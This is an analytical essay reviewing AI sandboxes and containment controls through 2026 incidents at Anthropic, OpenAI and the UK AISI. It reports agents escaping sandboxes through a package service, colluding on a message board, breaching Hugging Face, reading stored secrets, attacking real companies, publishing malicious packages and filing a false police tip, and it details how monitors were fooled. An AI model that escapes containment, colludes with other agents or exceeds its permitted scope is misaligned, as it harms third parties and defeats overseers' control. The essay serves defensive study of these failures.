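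Users can share a folder with Cowork as read-only, read and write, or read and write without deletion. The last option would prevent a repeat of Davidov's accident, but an agent that can overwrite a file can still destroy its contents. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* says that Cowork now asks before permanently deleting files. That protection does not apply to computer use, in which Claude operates the screen directly and can reach files outside the connected folders.

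Anthropic moved local tool servers from the VM to the host. They were hard to audit in the VM and tended to break when it was updated, and some needed access to other programs on the computer. They now run with the same permissions as any other program the user starts. Anthropic treats them like other software a user might install and lets administrators decide which to allow.

This comparison understates the risk, because an ordinary program doesn't usually take instructions from an agent that has just read a stranger's email. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports that the security company LayerX found a critical flaw affecting 50 extensions, which are packaged tool servers for Claude's desktop app. LayerX estimated that it could affect more than 10,000 users, and said Anthropic had decided not to fix it for the time being.

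Anthropic also moved the agent loop, the software that runs the conversation and selects the agent's next action, out of the VM. Before the change, Cowork was unusable whenever the VM failed to start. Anthropic says the move made little difference to security because the VM still confines the code that the agent runs. The VM does still confine that code, but in local sessions the agent's own file edits and web fetches now happen on the host, where the application's permission checks have to contain them. The VM therefore confines less of the agent's activity than it did in the first version.

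Cowork's network settings do not apply to web search, the web-fetching tool or tool servers. The web-fetching tool can open only search results and addresses that the user has shared. A tool server that sends email has no such limit, but administrators can turn off local servers and extensions on the computers they manage.

### Custom-built parts and long-tested ones

Anthropic concludes from its products that the weakest part is usually the one a company built itself. The hypervisors and two widely used tools that restrict programs' system calls worked, but the allowlist proxy, which Anthropic had written, was "the piece that failed".

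Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in which Claude Code acted on material from a project before the user had agreed to trust it. Those flaws were also in Anthropic's own code. The pattern makes sense, because capable attackers have been trying to break hypervisors for many years, while a new proxy has been tested only by its makers and a few reviewers.

The proxy is an awkward example, though. It allowed the upload because the address was on its approved list, and a long-tested commercial proxy with the same list would have done the same. The mistake was in the policy, which every company has to write for itself, so buying mature software would not have prevented it. The repair is also custom-built, so it deserves the same suspicion.

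A discovery two months after Anthropic's post complicates the lesson further. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that researchers at Accomplish AI escaped Cowork's VM on a Mac and could read and write files far outside the connected folder. They combined a flaw in the Linux kernel with Anthropic's decision to share the Mac's whole file system with the VM. Only the VM's administrator account was supposed to be able to use that share. The flaw was in Linux, which is among the most heavily tested software in the world, but Anthropic's decision turned control of the VM into access to the Mac.

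Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 Mac users had been exposed. Reports differ on whether the problem was fixed. 9to5Mac's *Claude Cowork escaped sandbox on Mac, gain full access to all files* describes it as patched but says some users remained vulnerable. According to The Next Web, Anthropic closed the report without a direct fix, and the next version avoided the problem by running in the cloud by default.

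Long-tested parts are still the better choice, but a company should plan for one of them to fail. If the VM had received only the chosen folder, an attacker who exploited the kernel flaw would have gained little beyond that folder.

### Intent, rigor and added risk

Cowork's boundary can be assessed as a substitute for having a person approve each risky step. The constraint is that the typical user cannot judge those steps, and the objective is to keep outsiders from obtaining the user's files.

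Before the repair, the network filter did well on rigor but failed on intent. It checked every connection from the VM consistently, whereas users tire of answering permission prompts. But it checked only whether the address was on a list, and the objective was to control who received the files. Anthropic's address was on the list, but files sent there could still reach the wrong recipient, so checking the address more often would not have helped.

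After the repair, the filter meets the intent for traffic from the VM to Anthropic. Whether it does so for the other approved domains depends on which ones the company has added. The default for large organisations is no network access, which makes this much easier to check. A company that permits a dozen outside services would have to check whether each one could be used to send files to a stranger.

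The "additional risk" criterion in PCI SSC's standard is harder to satisfy. When nobody approves each step, a mistake inside the folder can go further before anyone notices, and the VM removes monitoring that might have caught it. The token check doesn't help with either problem. Folder modes, deletion prompts and the event stream all help, but a company has to choose the safer folder mode and set up the stream itself. If it leaves those settings alone, an excellent allowlist will address the theft that PromptArmor demonstrated but won't prevent an accident like Davidov's.

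## OpenAI's test sandbox and the Hugging Face intrusion

Files left Cowork through an address that Anthropic could not take off its allowlist. OpenAI's sandbox for measuring how well its models can hack had a similar weak point, an internal service that supplied agents with software and had its own internet access. In July 2026, agents used that service to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

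Most public information about the incident comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report published with it. The security company CrowdStrike helped check the key findings. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, also spent six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines how the agents behaved and reasoned, so the account of the sandbox is mainly OpenAI's.

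### What isolation had to replace

OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. To keep refusals from hiding a model's ability, OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests from customers. The agents also ran without the production system prompt, which contains standing instructions to stay within bounds, and without auto-review, in which a second model checks risky tool calls. OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of many of its other agents, but not of these.

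Isolation had to make up for all of this. Each agent worked in its own container, with no direct connection to the internet. Some tasks required extra software, so OpenAI ran a third-party package service called Artifactory on its own network. When an agent requested a package, the service fetched it from the internet. This was a security measure, because the containers would otherwise have contacted public package sites directly, but it also gave agents access to a program that could reach the internet.

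OpenAI removed more safeguards than the test required. A classifier that blocks hacking would have defeated the purpose of a hacking test, but a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning would not have stopped the agent from solving the tasks. An instruction to stay inside the test environment might have made the model slightly more cautious, but the model could still have attacked the software it was given. In payment-card terms, the documented constraint would have justified switching off the classifiers but not the monitors.

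### From the first escape to the July rebuild

The problem began in training, several weeks before the intrusion. Some training tasks required files that the agents could not get. On May 8 an agent tried and failed to make the package service fetch material from the internet. On May 12 another agent left a note on the service asking whether anyone had a missing file. OpenAI had intended these agents to work alone, but more of them found the notes and began to use the service as a message board.

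On May 26, agents first got the package service to forward their requests to the internet. Around the same time, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and also saw instances of forbidden internet access.

A month later, on June 26, agents gained administrator control of the package service. The next day a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board and to reach other systems. The on-call staff decided that the run did not have to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports.

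The agents used the service so heavily that it crashed on July 4. While restoring it, responders discovered that someone had taken it over. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flawed function that had given agents administrator rights, and restricted the kinds of requests agents could make. A rebuilt service came online on July 6, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7. Agents were on the internet again shortly after midnight UTC on July 8.

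### A repair aimed at the wrong problem

The main repair closed the route by which agents had become administrators, but agents had reached the internet a month before any of them was an administrator. The rebuilt service still accepted requests from agents and could still make outside connections, the combination that had let agents reach the internet. The rebuild also erased the message board as a side effect, but agents set up a new one on July 8.

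On July 6 the rebuilt service rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses through it, but another attempt succeeded about 35 hours later. After a quick test, the repair could easily have seemed to work.

OpenAI says it had "tested and validated" the sandbox before the incident but does not describe the tests. The agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws in the package service, which a search for known flaws would have missed. An assessor could have identified the risk without knowing about these flaws, by assuming that an attacker had taken over the package service and checking what the attacker could reach from there. A diagram of the network would have shown that the attacker could reach the internet.

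On July 9 an agent took over the virtual machine around its container and tried to connect to the internet, but the ordinary outbound controls blocked the connection. The agent then went through the package service. An assessor who had tested only direct connections would have passed this sandbox, just as one who tried only unlisted sites would have passed Cowork's first filter.

After the break-in, the responders fixed the flaw, rebuilt the machine and restored the service, as security teams normally do. That routine makes sense when the attacker is somewhere else, but here the attackers were the models being tested, and restarting the tests brought them back. *What happened OpenAI and HuggingFace* calls letting the models carry on after the rebuild an "utterly insane move", which is harsh on responders who were following normal practice.

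The criticism is fairer when applied to OpenAI as a whole, because people in the company had seen the forbidden internet access in May and the message board in both May and June. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the board or understand its significance. In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that watching agents' logs closely is "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

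### The intrusion and the alert of July 19

The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks. On July 10, one agent found 14 working credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly and shared them on the message board. Over the next three days, agents combined exposed credentials with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 production servers and download four private code repositories.

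Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation*, reports that about 1,200 agents, all in separate sandboxes, used the message board between July 7 and 13, and that 700 joined the attack. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and a smaller share came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

The attack did not improve the agents' scores, because most of them already had the right answer by cheating and OpenAI's version of the grading program did not check how they had found it. They believed it would check because they had read the published description of the test.

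Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its data. On July 19 a security tool flagged unusual use of credentials linked to the package service, and responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents had gained administrator access to a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. OpenAI connected the two investigations on July 20 and announced its involvement on July 21.

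### What the retrospective tests found

After the incident, OpenAI tested whether its missing safeguards would have helped. It built an evaluation that measures how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI reports that this rate can be more than 100 times lower with the production system prompt and harness than with the lighter, generic prompts it uses to evaluate research models. A harness is the software that gives a model its instructions and carries out its tool calls.

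The technical report calls these experiments preliminary. It gives neither the number of runs nor the starting rate, and it identifies the harness as ChatGPT's in one place and Codex's in another. A fall that large is still hard to dismiss, and OpenAI achieved it with software it already had.

Making each agent 100 times less likely to join the attack would still not have been enough if the control had to keep every agent inside the sandbox. About seven of the 700 agents that joined would still have done so, or perhaps fewer, because agents drew each other into the attack. But a single agent that finds a way out can post the method for the rest.

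OpenAI also tested its monitors and found that its current system for reading models' written reasoning would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It separately ran auto-review on a set of recorded runs and found that the reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

Such a test can show that a monitor recognises behaviour that really occurred, which is better evidence than a made-up example, but not how the monitor would do against the next incident. For its review of past runs, OpenAI had used hindsight to improve how well its monitors spotted this kind of behaviour, and it does not say how much of that tuning went into the system that produced the one-day figure. It also gives no false-alarm rate, which matters because staff who get a hundred pages a night will respond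 differently from staff who get one.

Paging the people on call also does not stop anything by itself. The alert of June 27 came two weeks before the breach and correctly identified the test and the message board, but it led to a decision to carry on. An extra day's warning in July would have helped only if the people on call had decided to stop. OpenAI has also changed its response to the most severe alerts, and responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

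The other finding describes the incident itself and does not depend on a rerun. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, about 22%, but those tasks made up 93% of the ones agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) takes this as a sign that the agents were highly motivated to solve the hardest tasks. Time probably matters too, since an agent that solves its task quickly has no reason to keep exploring, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work. The data cannot separate the two explanations, but both suggest giving agents an acceptable way to stop. ExploitGym's creators had already warned that some of its tasks might be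 impossible.

### Was this a failure of alignment?

One objection is that the agent's poor alignment is to blame, not the sandbox. Alignment is the work of making a model behave as its developers intend, and a well-aligned agent would have reported that its task was impossible and stopped, even in a weak sandbox.

OpenAI's account supports much of this. OpenAI attributes the incident partly to reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well. The model behind most of the activity was trained with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, and the training had sometimes rewarded agents that cheated or tampered with their surroundings. Such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs. OpenAI also blames the agents' persistence, their unauthorised communication and their readiness to adopt one another's goals. One agent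 had doubts about running code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the board.

Other agents read the board, judged the activity unethical and left, so the models' training restrained some of them. But OpenAI lists the missing safeguards and the flaws in the package service among the causes.

The objection should carry limited weight in judging the sandbox as a substitute. OpenAI relied on isolation because it was testing an unfinished model with reduced safeguards. The sandbox was there to contain that model's misbehaviour, so the misbehaviour does not excuse the sandbox's failure. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* notes that Anthropic and Meta reported similar incidents, which also makes it less convincing to blame one badly trained model.

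The leak in the training sandbox also seems to have helped produce a model that was better at getting out of the test sandbox. OpenAI trained the research model during the weeks when agents had the message board and a way to reach the internet. It thinks that training reinforced the use of improvised channels and probably made the package service a more obvious place to leave messages.

Better alignment would still make containment easier, because fewer agents would try to get around it. OpenAI is now training models to recognise a broken task and stop, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them.

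### No path through a single compromise

In August OpenAI adopted a design rule that compromising a single workload or supporting service must not, by itself, give access to the internet or to other internal networks (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). This rule directly addresses the package service.

An assessor can check the rule without knowing any particular flaw. For each component an agent can reach, the assessor assumes the agent controls it completely and traces where the agent could go from there. If the agent could reach the internet, the design fails. The old sandbox failed at the package service. OpenAI has removed the service from that environment, which is more reliable than repairing it again.

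To satisfy the rule, OpenAI puts high-risk workloads behind two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one around the wider cluster. Technical controls prevent workloads and supporting services from changing their own network limits. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still reach.

The benefit depends on how independent the layers are. Suppose agents have a 5% chance of getting through each of two layers. If the layers fail independently, the chance of getting through both is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If they don't, the second 5% has to be replaced with the chance that an agent gets through the second layer after getting through the first. That chance could be close to 100% if both layers take their passwords from the same store and the agent finds the store while breaking the first layer. The second layer would then add almost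 nothing. Agents read secrets on July 19, so this is a practical concern.

In its technical report, OpenAI advises against assuming that any single control is fully robust, and calls for "additional compensating controls" against attacks on the security systems themselves. It uses the payment-card term loosely, to mean extra layers.

The rule does not cover two compromises in a row, which agents that work for days and share their discoveries may well achieve. OpenAI therefore also expanded its monitoring. Small classifiers examine a model's internal activity at every token (a short unit of text) and pass anything worrying to more capable automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

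### The September escape

On September 20, when the new controls were only partly in place, another agent that was training on a search task exploited a mistake in how its environment handled name lookups and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article on OpenAI's safety measures, reports that the monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review the case three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours.

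OpenAI was far better at detecting the problem than in the summer, when forbidden internet access had gone on for weeks, but it was less effective at stopping the job. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that a system that should have shut the job down automatically had failed. The system had presumably appeared to work until OpenAI needed it, as Equifax's inspection device had.

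The escape also exposes a gap in the wording of the August rule. A configuration mistake had left the path open, so the agent did not have to compromise a component. An assessor who applies the rule should therefore treat each possible configuration mistake like a compromise and ask whether a second control would still block the path. In this case, no second control did. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks for this route in two independent layers.

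### Offline training and a faster stop

On October 23, OpenAI announced that it would no longer give its frontier models, meaning its most capable ones, internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). This removes the exception, which goes further than guarding it. The drawback is that agents have to train in what OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls an "offline world", which has to stand in for the live sites and services their tasks would otherwise use.

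OpenAI surrounds that environment with a sandbox, a virtual machine and a boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. It has its strongest models work in teams to break through these barriers. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that OpenAI had isolated from each other.

Those results are a good argument for this kind of testing, since OpenAI had already hardened the environment after July. But a red team made up of today's models may miss flaws that a stronger model would find. The payment-card standard requires a substitute to remain adequate in the future, which is unusually hard when each new model may be better at escaping than the last. OpenAI runs the tests continually for this reason, and anyone copying the approach would want to repeat them before training a stronger model.

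OpenAI has also rebuilt how it stops research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts on the systems that run the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. OpenAI chose to have model output stop if Control Room itself goes down, accepting that a fault in one system could interrupt its research.

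The 35 seconds start when a person or program decides to stop the job. In July and September, most of the delay came before that decision. OpenAI's monitors now stop a job automatically if they detect that a model has reached the internet, which should remove the wait for a human decision in the clearest cases. But an automatic stop had already failed once, so OpenAI has to test this one regularly by triggering it.

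### Safety cases and the next stage

OpenAI has also begun to write down why it believes its safeguards are adequate. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the September pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A full safety case is a comprehensive, evidence-backed argument about a system's risk, already used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so its current documents evidently fall short of one.

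OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, describes when OpenAI relies on each safeguard. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI holds that alignment alone cannot yet be relied on to prevent harm during research, so the company must depend mainly on isolation and monitoring at that stage. When OpenAI's staff start using a model in their jobs, it leaves the isolated environment and gains access to the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. From then on, OpenAI depends much more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring.

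The containment measures therefore protect outsiders only while a model is in research. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and OpenAI says it will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is not good enough. An internal Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

In August, Fortune found it difficult to say whether OpenAI's new protocols were adequate because the company had released so few details. OpenAI has published far more since then, but outsiders still cannot test whether an agent could get out of the sandbox. Wijk and colleagues had access to records of what the agents did in July. Judging the new sandbox independently would require different access, including the red team's results and permission to attack the boundary.

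## Anthropic's evaluations: isolation that nobody had verified

OpenAI's agents had to exploit flaws to get out of their sandbox, but several Claude models that Anthropic tested in the first half of 2026 did not need to, because their supposedly offline test environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic learned of this in July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to check its own records.

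The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Irregular, an outside company that Anthropic uses for such tests, supplied the environment. Anthropic ran the models without the classifiers and monitoring that keep customers from misusing its released models, in order to measure what the models could do. The tested models still had their normal safety training, unlike the helpful-only versions in some other tests.

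Isolation therefore had to protect everyone outside the test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) accepts that testing without safeguards is safe only if the environment is properly contained. Anthropic and Irregular both thought it was, but they had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and neither had carefully checked every route to the internet.

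Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction noting that, according to Anthropic, the models did not "escape". This matters to an assessor because a stronger sandbox wouldn't have helped if someone had left the same connection open, but a simple connection test might have revealed it.

### What the review found and missed

Anthropic began its review on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. It examined 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. By the next day it had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model had broken into the systems of a real organisation. In four of the six runs, the model attacked the same company. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the break-in.

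Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate doesn't measure the chance that a model with an open connection will attack a stranger, because many of the models in those runs may never have looked for a connection or found one.

The count was also incomplete. In August, while gathering transcripts for an independent review by METR, Anthropic found more runs with internet access that its search had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), one of them contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them more closely, and found nothing else as serious.

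Even after the first three incidents, Anthropic did not have a reliable list of which test environments were online. The model in the January incident had found the same way out that another model used months later, and nobody noticed it in the meantime. As with Equifax's inspection device, the fault did not interrupt anyone's work, because a capture-the-flag test still produces a score when the environment has an internet connection it shouldn't have.

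### How the models treated real targets

| Model | Runs | What it made of the real systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | Part of the exercise | It used up its budget |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Real, but part of the exercise | In the run studied most closely, the target stopped responding |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Simulated | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | 1 | Simulated, and later real | It stopped by itself |

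Opus 4.7's fictional target had almost the same name as a real company. When the model could not find the flag, it searched more widely, found the real company's site and attacked it. It eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be unacceptable, but it then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the date as 2026.

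The environment shut down the research model's target machine after 24 hours. The model went looking for it, tested whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly concluded that this internet was a sealed replica. After breaking into one company's system, the model recognised a real company's name and stopped.

In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that its newest model was the one that stopped, but the company's later experiments gave less reason for encouragement. When researchers restarted the research model from the moment of recognition and let it take up to ten more actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of the continuations.

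The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It found that it could not finish and tried to give up, but the command failed because of a fault in the test software. It then looked for other ways to reach the target and broke into a stranger's machine. Over the whole run, it tried to give up seven more times. Anthropic considers this the least worrying of the four incidents, largely because the model had tried to stop.

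### A false statement about the outer control

Anthropic stated in the prompt that the model had no internet access. This would have been harmless if true, but the model did have access, and the statement gave it a reason to treat every system it could reach as part of the exercise.

The company was relying on the sandbox, but the model's own restraint should have been a second barrier. The prompt made that restraint depend on the sandbox, because a model that believes it is sealed off has less reason to guard against harming outsiders. Both barriers then relied on the belief that the sandbox was sealed, much as two network layers can rely on the same password store, so one configuration error could weaken both.

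In an experiment on the research model, researchers inserted a sentence into its reasoning at the point where it had originally stopped. The model never backed off when the sentence stated that the internet was simulated, and always did when it stated that the situation was real. Because the researchers edited the model's reasoning and not the original prompt, the experiment measures the effect of the model's belief about whether the situation was real, but not how much of that belief came from the prompt.

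The false statement also explains little of the behavior of Opus 4.7, which identified the company as real but treated attacking it as permitted. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. In reruns of the incident, Opus 4.7 took some action against the real site 69% of the time, and extra evidence that the company was real barely changed that rate. Adding a notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the action was limited to reading. An explicit prohibition in the user's message cut the rate to zero.

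### The revised explanation

Anthropic's July report described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The company argued that its models had attacked real systems because they believed those systems were simulated. In September Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation. It conceded that Claude's own statements were not enough evidence for firm conclusions about what Claude had believed.

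The September report identifies two kinds of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other is recklessness, a willingness to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm.

The evidence of bias is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to state that it might be real, but did not significantly change what the model did. It dropped its original plan only when a line in the output unambiguously identified the host as live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to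 publish the package in 22% of continuations.

This makes the false statement less important than it seemed in July, at least for Mythos 5. The model was capable of recognising the real internet, and the prompt gave it an excuse not to. But the sandbox was still at fault. Even after the revision, Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been offline as intended.

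To see whether newer models would behave better, Anthropic built a simulated capture-the-flag test whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious code or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs. Among the newer models, Opus 5 did so in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

These rates do not predict how often the models would cause harm in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to draw out bad behaviour and Anthropic doesn't know how often such conditions arise elsewhere. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also did harm only after concluding, correctly, that their surroundings were fake. The improvement over Mythos 5 is large enough to matter, but a company could not leave a connection open and rely on a model that misbehaves in nearly a third of such tests.

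### The practices of August 31

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that its tests had mostly depended on "a single layer of defense", which was how the environment was set up. Anthropic had spent the spring strengthening its own security, for example by blocking outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, but in doing so it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

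The company paused its cybersecurity evaluations and drew up a set of practices. It follows these practices itself and has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to them.

Evaluations have no internet access by default. They run in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the service that runs the model, and the access keys for that service stay outside the sandbox. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes out of scope. An assessor should still check what an agent could do through the one permitted connection, because Cowork's files had left through an address of this kind.

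**Verification before every evaluation.** Someone confirms each time that the environment is sealed, because the configuration may have changed since the last check. The tester needs to try to reach the internet from every machine the agent might take over. The research model got out through its target machines, which were online, so a test from the model's own machine might have found nothing. Such a test would also have found nothing at OpenAI, where agents got out through the package service.

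The evaluator also has the model look for weaknesses, first by studying the configuration and then by trying to escape. People closely supervise the test, which is offline, and the model is told to stop and report if it succeeds. Ordinary red teams may be less capable than the agent they are preparing for, and using the model under test avoids this problem. But one attempt can easily miss an escape route that turns up once in a thousand runs, so Anthropic wants long testing before a large evaluation.

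**Solvable tasks.** The evaluator confirms that a legitimate solution exists, because agents with an impossible task tend to search elsewhere. This check would not have been enough for the research model or the early Opus 4.6, since both lost their targets partway through. A working way to give up would help in such cases. When Anthropic gave the research model a command for ending a broken task without penalty, the model always used it within four turns of finding its target gone. At a later point, when the model had already been debating whether the internet was real, it used the command within ten turns only 40% of the time.

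Every prompt states the permitted targets, actions and network limits. Anthropic wants evaluators to phrase these limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the sandbox does allow access, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and may mislead the model.

However, instructions can become less effective during a long run. In reruns of the Mythos 5 incident, a reminder of the permitted scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the latest message, but only 40% of the time when the model had taken three more turns after it. The original run lasted almost 1,900 actions. The reruns began when the model was already on a harmful course, so an instruction at the start might work better. Even so, it is no replacement for the sandbox.

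A live monitor watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes out of scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it relied on the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. A monitor that relies on the agent's description of its surroundings can thus fail for the same reason as the agent. A rule that raises an alarm at any outside connection doesn't have this weakness.

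Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. It built them after discovering the incidents, so the next incident will be a harder test of them.

While the evaluations were paused, Anthropic also checked its own recent evaluations. It found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to harm outside the sandbox. Irregular's environment was therefore not the only one with faulty configuration.

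### The UK AI Security Institute's open connection

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access, according to its *Incident Report*, published on August 4. The agents needed to download tools, and AISI wanted to test them under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. It also switched off the developers' classifiers against hacking.

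AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that harm was sometimes narrowly avoided through human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

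AISI's virtual machines kept the agents away from its other systems, and no agent tried to break out of them. But a sandbox has to be judged separately for each group it is supposed to protect, and this one had nothing to stop an agent from harming the public.

Willison was surprised that AISI had used no network sandboxing, and found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given that the classifiers were also off. AISI says it had judged open access to be an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. The payment-card criterion that a control must work now and in the future also applies to a decision to go without a control. Such a decision needs a review date, or at least a review whenever a stronger model arrives.

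The AISI case also helps separate the effect of the false statement from the model's other problems, because AISI intended its agents to use the internet and Mythos 5 still persuaded itself to attack people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the evaluation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. A truthful prompt is worth having, but it would not have made an open connection safe.

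AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual outgoing traffic on July 28, three days after the activity began. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour. It has since been adding live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable, much as Anthropic has.

AISI is instead building finer network controls that should preserve some realism, and its staff now have to justify internet access for each evaluation. AISI already used such controls in all its other evaluations, so the technology was available. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that by October, open internet access was no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. AISI (2026) now holds that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether [the models] behave as expected".

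### The October disclosure and the cut-off

Until October, the known incidents had all occurred in hacking tests, where a model has instructions to attack something. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes incidents in more ordinary work. Claude models had submitted sensitive forms on real websites, used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used outside services to get past limits in their web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less severe than the hacking incidents.

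One case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. Anthropic had asked it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and used the form there to claim that it might have information, though it had none.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and that it never reached the police. The police learned of it when Anthropic notified them on October 7, 81 days later. They called the delay "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

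Haiku had instructions not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But Anthropic admits that these instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A list of forbidden actions, like a list of forbidden websites, allows anything its author forgot. The prompt could instead have named the few kinds of form the model was allowed to submit.

Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, as *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also reports. The suspension lasts until the company confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". It covers evaluations, but some of the unintended actions occurred while staff were using Claude for their own work, where cutting off the internet would often make Claude useless.

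### Why filtering by site would not have been enough

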